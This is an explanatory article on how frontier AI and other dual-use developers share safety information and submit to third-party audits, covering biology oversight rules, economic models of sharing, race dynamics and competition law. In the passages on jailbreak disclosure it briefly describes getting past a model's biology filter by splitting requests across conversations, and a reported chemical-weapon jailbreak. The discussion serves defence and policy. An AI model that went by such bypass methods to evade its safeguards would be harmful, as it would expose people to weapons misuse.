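# Information sharing and third-party auditing among developers of dual-use technology

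## Dual-use research and the two tools: sharing and auditing

Information sharing and third-party auditing are two ways of governing the companies and laboratories that develop dual-use technology. Under information sharing, developers tell one another, or a government, what they have learned about flaws, threats and safeguards. Under third-party auditing, an independent outsider with access to non-public information checks a developer's safety claims. Aviation, nuclear power and arms control have decades of experience with one or both. Companies that build frontier AI (general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached) began adopting these practices around 2023.

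Research is dual-use when its results can be used for both benefit and serious harm. A virologist who alters an animal virus so that it infects a new host may learn which wild strains to watch and what a vaccine would have to do. The same experiment also produces a new pathogen and a method for making it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes of this type, including a changed host range, greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. It bars federal funding for work that seeks any of these outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could significantly harm society.

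The standard example in cybersecurity is a program that searches software for flaws, which the software's maintainer can use to write a patch and an intruder can use to break in. In biology a single finding may be dual-use, while in AI it is often a whole system. A model that explains laboratory methods to a student and probes a bank's network at the bank's request has skills that a terrorist or a thief could also use.

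### Why the developer usually knows first

A developer works with the technology before anyone else has it. Its staff run the experiments, keep the records and see the failures that are never published. The American biology rules therefore require the scientist in charge of a project to decide whether it could fall into the prohibited class, and to attest to the answer in writing. If work already under way may have fallen into that class, the scientist must halt it at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

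In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect non-public information about AI systems to matter more over time. Companies may use some dangerous systems only internally, or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails, and tests of the public product would miss both. Companies also withhold some details, such as how someone might misuse a model to make a chemical or biological weapon, because publishing them would help people who want to do so.

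Developers have the best access to their systems but not always the best judgement about them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers' foresight is limited, and cite pre-release tests in which the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

### Two problems

If a developer repairs a failure and tells nobody, a rival that uses similar methods may well make the same mistake, and the public is harmed twice. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives this as a reason for AI companies to disclose incidents and near misses to each other, and adds that doing so reduces duplicated safety research. He does not measure the effect, though the logic is hard to fault where developers build in similar ways.

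The other problem is that people outside the industry have trouble checking a company's safety claims. When a company announces that its model refuses to help with weapons, a customer, insurer or regulator can do little more than read the announcement and try the product. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The company also has a conflict of interest, since it both profits from a release and judges whether the release is safe. A careless firm can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less. Publishing more would only partly help, because some of the evidence should stay confidential and much of it takes an expert to interpret.

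Sharing addresses repeated failures, and auditing addresses claims that outsiders can't otherwise check. Each works better with the other. In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder discovers that users can get past its model's filter for dangerous biology questions by spreading a request over several conversations. It builds a monitor that links conversations together, and tells its rival Birch about the flaw and the monitor. Birch has reason to be doubtful, because the monitor is expensive and slows the product, and Alder would gain if Birch installed something slow and useless. An auditor who has read Alder's logs and rerun its tests can confirm that the flaw is real and that the monitor catches most attempts.

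Some months later the same auditor examines a third company, Cedar, which claims that its own filter is robust. Cedar tested it honestly, but only within single conversations. An auditor who had never heard of Alder's discovery would probably repeat those tests and pass the filter. This auditor spreads the requests across several conversations, and the filter fails. Brundage and colleagues list this as a benefit of auditing, because auditors who work with several companies can spot patterns and pass on good safeguards. Alder would have to agree to its discovery being used this way, since auditors normally work under a duty of confidence.

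### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that need different rules, although people often use "information sharing" for any flow of safety information. The Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

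| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, without waiting for an event | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among all who take part | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Participants | Developers, researchers, governments | The company concerned and a regulator or oversight body | The developer's own staff, affected parties and any outside help |
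| Purpose | Common learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

If a criminal exploited Alder's flaw, Alder's engineers would respond by closing the route and tracing the damage. Its lawyers would report the attack to an authority if the law required it. Alder would be sharing information if it gave Birch the pattern of the attack so that Birch could look for it. Sharing is usually voluntary, while a duty to report generally comes from law or regulation.

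The boundary between sharing and reporting is open to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum wants near misses and other minor warning signs to go mainly through voluntary channels. It argues that a broad legal duty to report would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that companies will say less in a sharing forum if doing so can trigger that duty. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. The point about incentives is still sound, but voluntary sharing lets each company decide whether anyone else hears of a near miss. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, as shown in the slides it presented at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST in the same month.

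### Evaluation, verification and audit

The terms for checking are used just as loosely. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Counting how often a model completes a set of hacking tasks is an evaluation. Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

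The proposal defines an audit of a frontier AI developer as a combination of evaluation and verification that requires deep access to non-public information. Outsiders who test a model only through the public product are therefore evaluating it rather than auditing it, however skilled they are. The proposal also grades audits by how much they establish, using a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

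A separate distinction concerns who does the checking. In first-party review an organisation examines itself. In second-party review the examiner has a direct stake in the work, as a customer or a funder does. Third-party review belongs to someone independent of both. The U.S. Government uses all of these in its biology policy:

- The scientist attests that the project is not dangerous. If it might be, a committee of at least five experts at the same institution weighs the risks and benefits with the scientist. Both steps are first-party review, although the committee's members may have no conflict of interest with the research in front of them.
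- The funding agency reviews every attestation on the proposals it is considering. This is second-party review.
- An independent third-party review body makes a recommendation on each potentially dangerous project that an agency is considering for funding. It may also pick out at random, and audit, up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, the ones in which a scientist has declared that a project falls outside the rules.

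The random check is verification in the strict sense, because it tests a specific claim. But the policy caps it at 25% and sets no minimum. The agencies that fund the research also set up the review body, so its independence will depend on who sits on it and who funds it. The labels can also fail in AI. Felstead cites a pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. A rival is independent of the company it tests but has an obvious commercial interest in the result.

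### What information is at stake

Safety-relevant information varies widely, and some of it is worth money to a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum members' voluntary agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. A fuller list adds incidents, safeguards and development plans. The last column of the table reflects what a rival could do with each item.

| Kind of information | Example | Use for safety | Does it also help a competitor? |
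|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | A way of phrasing requests that defeats a safeguard | Others test their own systems for it | Little, apart from the embarrassment to the owner |
| Threat actors | The methods of a group that tries to steal models | Others block the same group | Hardly at all |
| Incidents | An account of how a system caused harm, or nearly did | Others avoid a repeat | Somewhat: the account may expose the system's design and hurt its owner's reputation |
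| Capability levels | A finding that an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack | Others prepare for the same ability in their own models | Yes: it shows what the next product can do |
| Safeguards | The design of a monitor for misuse | Others adopt it | Yes: it saves them the cost of inventing it |
| Development plans | The date and size of the next training run | Governments and other developers time their precautions | Yes, more than anything else here |

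Capability levels are awkward to share because news that a rival's model can now do something dangerous is both a warning and evidence that the rival's approach works. Sharing development plans raises a legal difficulty as well as a commercial one, since Felstead lists the exchange of competitively sensitive information among the ways cooperation on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny.

Developers may keep information secret to prevent misuse as well as to protect their competitive position. Safety information can itself be dual-use, because a precise description of a flaw helps defenders fix it and attackers exploit it. The two reasons for secrecy often apply to different information. Details of a flaw may be very useful to a criminal but almost useless to a rival, while the date of a training run interests a rival far more than a criminal. A rule that treats both as "confidential" without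 distinguishing between them will protect some items too much and others too little.

### Where the idea came from

Biologists tried voluntary restraint long before anyone proposed inspection. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type introduced resistance genes into bacteria that lacked that resistance, and the other linked the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

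The letter led to a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk on a four-level scale (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). They also agreed that scientists should put off experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, experiments with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. All interested investigators were to have free access to safer hosts and vectors, the bacteria and DNA carriers that biologists weaken so that they hardly multiply outside a laboratory.

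That last promise, to share a safeguard, was information sharing in nearly the modern sense. Asilomar had no counterpart to auditing. Berg and colleagues asked scientists to use the statement as a guide until governments wrote their own codes, and left each scientist to judge whether an experiment needed stricter containment.

Formal rules followed when the US National Institutes of Health introduced guidelines for recombinant DNA nearly fifty years ago. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a draft policy to replace them (NIH 2026). Rules aimed specifically at dual-use research came much later. A 2012 federal policy set up oversight of "dual use research of concern" in the life sciences, and a second policy, published in the Federal Register (2014), extended oversight duties to research institutions. The government issued another version in 2024 and replaced it in July 2026, according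 to the new policy's page on the website of ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office.

The new system is not yet fully running. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency writes its own requirements, and gives the government 90 days, until mid-October 2026, to set up the review body. The U.S. Government only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and the policy generally does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new forms of biological agents.

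Like the biologists, the AI companies began with promises. In July 2023, seven of them made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to have outsiders test their systems before release and to share information about risks with governments and each other. The Frontier Model Forum started the same month. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes its mandate as establishing secure channels for sharing such information among companies, governments and others. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing them.

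Neither set of commitments gave outsiders the right to inspect anything. Brundage and colleagues describe compliance with voluntary commitments as uneven. When developers share non-public information with outside assessors, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also heavily influence the assessment's timing, its scope and how much of it is published.

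## Why competitors share or withhold safety information

Voluntary commitments let each company decide what to tell its rivals. If Alder, the hypothetical company that found a way around its own biology filter, tells Birch about the flaw and shares the monitor, it helps a competitor. Alder's managers will want to know what the company gets in return.

### A decision rule

On purely selfish grounds, a developer shares a piece of safety information when

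p·e + r > c

where:

- p is the fall in the chance of an accident at the rival once the rival has the information
- e is what that accident would cost the sharer
- r is the expected value of whatever the rival gives back because of the sharing
- c is the competitive and legal cost of sharing.

The term e is there because customers and legislators don't always distinguish between companies. An accident at Birch could frighten Alder's customers or lead to rules that bind Alder too.

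Suppose Alder's information would cut Birch's chance of an accident by 20 percentage points (p = 0.2) and the accident would cost Alder $30 million (e = 30). Alder expects information worth $4 million in return, and sharing would cost it $7 million. The left side is 6 + 4 = 10, more than the 7 it costs to share, so Alder shares. If the accident would cost Alder only $10 million, the left side falls to 2 + 4 = 6 and Alder withholds. With the other numbers unchanged, Alder shares only if the accident would cost it more than $15 million (e > 15).

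These numbers are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate any of them, but the rule still shows whether a change makes sharing more or less worthwhile. If Birch doubts the warning and does nothing, p is close to zero, so sharing is more worthwhile when an auditor confirms the flaw. If Birch's customers would move to Alder after an accident, e could be negative.

This calculation includes only the effects on Alder. Suppose the accident would also cost Birch $50 million and the public $200 million. Reducing its probability by 20 percentage points would then be worth $50 million to them combined. When e is 10, Alder withholds the information because sharing it would leave Alder $1 million worse off, and Birch and the public forgo that $50 million benefit.

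Free-riding follows from the term r, which counts only what Birch gives back *because* Alder shared. If Birch can take the warning and offer nothing in return, r is zero, and even with e at 30, Alder gains 6 from sharing and loses 7. Birch faces the same calculation when it finds a flaw, so neither has enough reason to share its discoveries, though each wants the other's.

Competitors can have reason to share information if they get something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, an analysis of competition over risky technology, describes a bargain in which the trailing developer agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. In some circumstances, the agreement needs no outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it.

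*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines the wider problem that companies might underinvest in safety under competitive pressure. It names five conditions that favour cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large benefit when everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a bad outcome for all if all cheat. Applied to sharing, trust raises r, a small loss from cooperating alone means a low c, and a bad outcome for all resembles a high e. The rule has no term for the gain from cheating because it covers only the sharer's side, but that gain affects whether Birch will ever reciprocate.

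### Free-riding in cybersecurity

Economists took up this problem after the US government began to encourage Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), industry bodies through which members exchange news of attacks and defences. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms. Each spends an amount x on its own security and passes on a fraction θ of what the spending yields. Firm 1's chance of a breach, P₁, falls with its own spending x₁ and with θ₂x₂, the part of firm 2's work that reaches it. If a breach would cost it L₁, firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimise

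P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂)·L₁ + x₁

which is its expected loss plus its spending.

Suppose first that an outside body sets the fraction of its work that each firm must share, and can enforce it. In the simplest version of the model, information from the other firm is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending, so each firm cuts its budget by exactly the value of what it receives. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firms spend 10 and 8 when they share nothing. When the first shares a quarter of its work and the second shares half, their spending falls to a little under 7 and a little over 6, and both get the same protection as before. Their combined outcome would be better if they spent about 6.4 and 8.4, but neither firm considers the value of its work to the other.

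The result changes when each firm chooses what fraction to share. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 spends less on security, and firm 1 receives less in return, so r in the decision rule is negative. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither firm would change alone, is for both to share nothing. Strictly, a firm that receives nothing is indifferent in this model, because it has nothing to lose by sharing, but any small competitive cost would be enough to stop it from sharing.

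Gordon and colleagues reach this bleak result even though their model leaves out rivalry. They assume that a breach at one firm neither helps nor harms the other, so that they can isolate subtler barriers to sharing. They acknowledge that a firm that profits from its rival's breach has a further reason to stay silent. They also leave out shared reputation, which would give firms a reason to share.

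They also find that enforced sharing always lowers a firm's total costs but does not always make a breach less likely. In one example, a firm that receives help cuts its own spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose, but the people whose data it holds get no part of that saving. An AI company that relied on a rival's tests and cut back its own could produce the same effect.

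Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the losses the other members actually suffer, minus a fixed rebate equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each firm would then bear the full cost of withholding information. The association would have to verify members' losses and know how each firm's security responds to spending, which would be hard for ordinary hacking and harder still for rare AI accidents. A 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues found that sharing was modest in practice. About 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

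### When closer competition encourages sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, restored competition to the model and reached a more hopeful answer. Their two firms sell similar products, decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Sharing can hurt a firm, because news of a breach may leak and drive customers away. Next Generation Software Services feared such leaks, and in January 2003 it severed ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, after claiming that CERT had passed its vulnerability information to third parties. Sharing also helps both firms in the model, because customers who know the firms are cooperating on security trust them more and buy more.

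In this model, the closest competitors share the most. When one firm shares, demand for its rival's product grows and the rival raises its price, which lets the sharer charge more too. Firms with similar products gain more from this because they would otherwise compete harder on price. Sharing by one firm also leads the other to share and invest more, the reverse of the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues describe.

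The result depends on cooperation reassuring customers. If it put them off, Gal-Or and Ghose find that the firms would share nothing. The result also requires that a firm's investment in security not take too many customers from its rival. Whether these conditions hold for frontier AI is an empirical question. A bank choosing between two AI models may care about price and capability and barely notice whether the vendors exchange warnings, in which case the older economic model is probably the better guide. Part of the firms' gain also comes from higher prices, so extensive sharing doesn't prove that customers benefit.

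### Why news of a capability is different

In both models the firms exchange news of hazards, which helps them defend themselves. News of a capability can make a firm less safe. If Birch learns how far it is behind Alder, it may skip some tests to catch up. The news would then make an accident at Birch more likely, so p in the decision rule would be negative.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

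A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0, where η stands for enmity. At η = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the gap between them, Δ, determines how careful the leader can be. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must drop its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − η)s, where η is enmity. The laggard gains by overtaking if s − Δ is greater than (1 − η)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/η. The leader therefore limits its safety to Δ/η. With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.3, it accepts a 70% risk of disaster to stay in front.

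Teams that know only their own capability behave differently. The weak ones take risks and the strong ones can afford to be careful, so a reckless team wins only if every team is weak. Teams that know nothing, even about themselves, all choose the same level of safety. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (η) | Range of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
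|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but no policy could make companies forget what they can do, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Full knowledge is more dangerous in the first two rows but safer in the third, where enmity is moderate and risk-taking matters much more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep their knowledge secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

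The model covers only information about capability, so it is not a case against sharing flaws or safeguards. No team in it can pass on a discovery that makes precautions easier to take. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other's later moves. Even the smallest lead guarantees victory, which is rarely true of research.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that last assumption. They model two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

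exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning, and as m grows without limit the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find that they are far apart, but they may cut corners to get ahead if they find that they are close. The danger from close races outweighs the benefit only when m is high. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier condition at about m = 6.

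The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases do not test the theory, because the paper has no independent measure of how decisive each race was. The missile case does suggest that making a claim nobody can check may do more harm than saying nothing.

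For AI companies, whether openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy depends largely on whether a lead of a few months brings a lasting advantage. If rivals soon catch up and keep selling, the race isn't very decisive and openness is probably safer. If the first company to reach some threshold can shut out the rest, Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness applies in full.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities worried him more, because it could make the race closer around the time that advanced AI arrives. A leader with rivals close behind would risk losing its lead by using any safety method that causes delay.

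### Watching a rival over time

In a long race, news about capabilities can be useful because companies can respond to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from a September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

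In the model, each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The firms are pacing if both keep to speed g, and racing if both go at full speed.

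A rival's progress is visible only when it deploys a model, after a lag L. During that time a firm can race unseen and build up a lead of L(1 − g). The other firm may start to race when it finds out, but it can't undo the lead. The outcome depends on how large the risk of disaster is:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails whatever the lag
- from that level up to (1 − g)α, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough
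- from (1 − g)α upwards, pacing can last at any lag.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented values, let α be 0.5, β 0.3 and g 0.5, with a discount rate of 0.3 a year and a constant yearly risk whenever capability is ahead of safety. The two limits are then 0.10 and 0.25. At a risk of 0.15, pacing can survive if firms hide their progress for no more than about 1.8 years. At 0.20, the maximum hiding time rises to about 4.6 years because a firm that races has more to lose.

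Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator. But racing remains a possible equilibrium at every lag, so openness allows restraint but does not guarantee it. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), deals with firms that can only stop permanently. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to stop first.

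These findings conflict with those of Armstrong and colleagues less than they seem to. Learning that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners in a race with a single choice, but in a continuing race, a firm that knows its rival will see it speed up has a reason not to cut them. This deterrent requires regular, trustworthy information about current progress, which one dramatic announcement does not provide.

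### When an exchange breaks competition law

Part of c, the cost of sharing, is legal risk. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers, regardless of any benefits. When competitors only exchange information, courts generally weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. An exchange is harder to defend if the market has few sellers and if the information is recent, detailed and about prices or plans. It can also serve as evidence of a hidden agreement.

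European law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an exchange of commercially sensitive information, such as future prices, can be unlawful even without proof that it affected the market. Companies can still defend a restriction if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition.

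In both the United States and Europe, sharing a technical description of a flaw carries little antitrust risk because it doesn't reveal Alder's prices or next release to Birch. Sharing the date and size of a training run is riskier, and sharing the capabilities of an unreleased model falls between the two. Lawyers can reduce the risk by removing commercial detail and sending the information through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum designed its members' information-sharing arrangement partly to comply with antitrust law.

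In April 2014, the two US competition agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical, like the signature of malicious software, and very different from prices or business plans. The statement reassures companies about how the agencies see the law, but it gives no immunity and does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

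Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act exempts these exchanges from antitrust law, though price-fixing, market division and boycotts remain illegal. It also bars lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information.

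It only partly fits AI. Alder could probably rely on it to warn Birch about a group that steals model weights, since that is an attack on a computer system. It is less clear whether it covers a prompt that draws biological weapons advice out of a model, because using the prompt does not require breaking into anything. It almost certainly does not cover a finding that a new model is good at biology.

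The Act also lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few weeks, then extended it to 30 September 2026. Information shared after that date will be protected only if Congress renews the Act again, and a company's lawyers would have to confirm the renewal before relying on it. Information shared while the Act was in force remains protected.

### Sharing a flaw and agreeing to slow down

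Companies that tell each other about a flaw can still compete as hard as before, but an agreement to slow development limits competition and may violate antitrust law even if the companies' motives are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the idea that competition itself was harmful.

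Technical cooperation between competitors can easily become illegal collusion, as it did among carmakers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust. Some topics, such as common standards for refilling the systems' tanks, raised no competition concerns, but the companies also reached an understanding not to clean exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of about €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The US Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969, accusing American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and settled it by a consent decree.

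Unlike those companies, which held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one that might endanger it. A court might give weight to that difference, but no company could count on this when signing an agreement.

The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe needs no agreement. Each firm slows down because it expects the other to race otherwise, and in the model, transparency about progress keeps this pacing stable. American law generally permits companies to act alike if each decides independently. But if they also sent each other regular reports on internal progress, a prosecutor could argue that the reports were a way to police a secret agreement.

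### Shared documents in lawsuits

A company may also worry about private lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Suppose a criminal misuses Alder's model a year after Alder wrote to Birch about the flaw. The victims' lawyers will want that letter because it proves that Alder knew of the flaw when it wrote to Birch. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, but that rule doesn't cover a warning written before the accident. If the letter included advice from Alder's lawyers, Alder might also lose the right to keep that advice confidential once it sends the letter to a rival.

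This can change the decision. If the letter raises Alder's chance of losing a $100 million case by three percentage points, c rises from 7 to 10. The left side of the rule is also 10, so Alder no longer gains by sharing.

The Frontier Model Forum lists fear of legal liability as one of the things that quickly erode the value of sharing, but it offers no measurements. Withholding information also carries legal risk. The same letter would be evidence to a jury that Alder had tried to warn others, while a company that found a dangerous flaw and hid it might fare worse.

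### Safe harbours and the fear of collusion

A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects defined conduct from liability, would lower c. American law already has several besides the 2015 Act. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, as amended, lets companies that notify the authorities of a joint research venture face only actual damages in an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain safety reports that hospitals make to specialist organisations out of most lawsuits.

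A similar law for AI could exempt the exchange of listed kinds of safety information from competition law and stop plaintiffs and regulators from using shared documents against the company that shared them. If such a law removed $3 million of Alder's $7 million cost, Alder would share even if a rival's accident would cost it only $10 million, because the $6 million benefit of sharing would exceed the remaining $4 million cost. The law would not reduce that $4 million, which Alder would lose by helping a competitor.

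The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could shelter collusion. The companies with the most to share are also the market leaders. They could use protected discussions to agree on when to release products, or to settle on safeguards too expensive for smaller rivals. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics already warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing can also raise prices even when nobody intends it to.

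Careful drafting could answer part of the objection. A statute could cover information about flaws, threats and incidents but exclude prices, release dates and development plans. It could also require companies to keep records that a competition authority may inspect. It could expire unless legislators renew it, though the history of the 2015 Act shows that expiry dates weaken companies' confidence. In litigation, the law could protect the shared report but not the underlying facts, just as the patient safety law does not protect original medical records, so Alder could not keep an old test result out of court by attaching it to a letter to Birch.

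A narrow safe harbour would not cover an agreement to slow down, because it excludes the dates and plans that companies would need to discuss. They would need a separate exemption, and legislators would have to trust the companies not to use it for profit, or trust a monitor to prevent that.

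## How safety findings pass between rival developers

If Alder's managers and lawyers agree to share safety findings, each finding still has to reach someone at Birch who can use it. Alder must notice the flaw, confirm it, remove commercial detail, mark who may read the report, and send it directly or through a hub. Birch must then act on the report and tell Alder what happened. Security teams at banks and software companies have worked roughly this way since the late 1990s, and AI developers have borrowed most of their methods.

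### Discovery and confirmation

Alder's staff may never think to tell other developers about the flaw. An engineer who repairs a filter has no particular reason to wonder whether Birch built the same one. Outsiders who find flaws often have nobody to tell. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Both authors work for organisations that test AI systems and would gain from better treatment of testers, but anyone can check which companies publish a reporting route.

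Someone other than the finder should then reproduce the flaw. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, a second security engineer checks that each report is accurate and reproducible. Flaws in AI models are harder to reproduce than those in ordinary software, because a prompt that works on one attempt can fail on the next, and the developer may have updated the model in between. Alder should therefore give the attack's success rate and the exact model version it tested. Otherwise Birch may try the attack once, see a refusal and dismiss the warning.

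Birch also needs to know how serious the flaw is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first item rates 0 overall. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate 0. Ratings go out of date, so whoever stores them has to redo them.

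Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and benefit from rating the problems as minor. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating system, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system resembles CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rank software flaws. A common scale would help Birch understand what Alder means by "severe", but Alder could still rate its own flaw too low unless somebody else did the grading.

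### Removing detail and limiting who may read it

Alder's report now mixes details Birch needs, such as the pattern of the attack and how the monitor links conversations, with details it doesn't, such as customer names and the date of the next release. Sharing the unneeded details would give a rival commercial intelligence and risk breaking competition law, but if Alder removes too much, Birch can't reproduce the flaw. A careful legal review prevents improper disclosure but can take weeks, during which Birch's filter stays open to the attack. A standard form, agreed in advance, would save much of that time.

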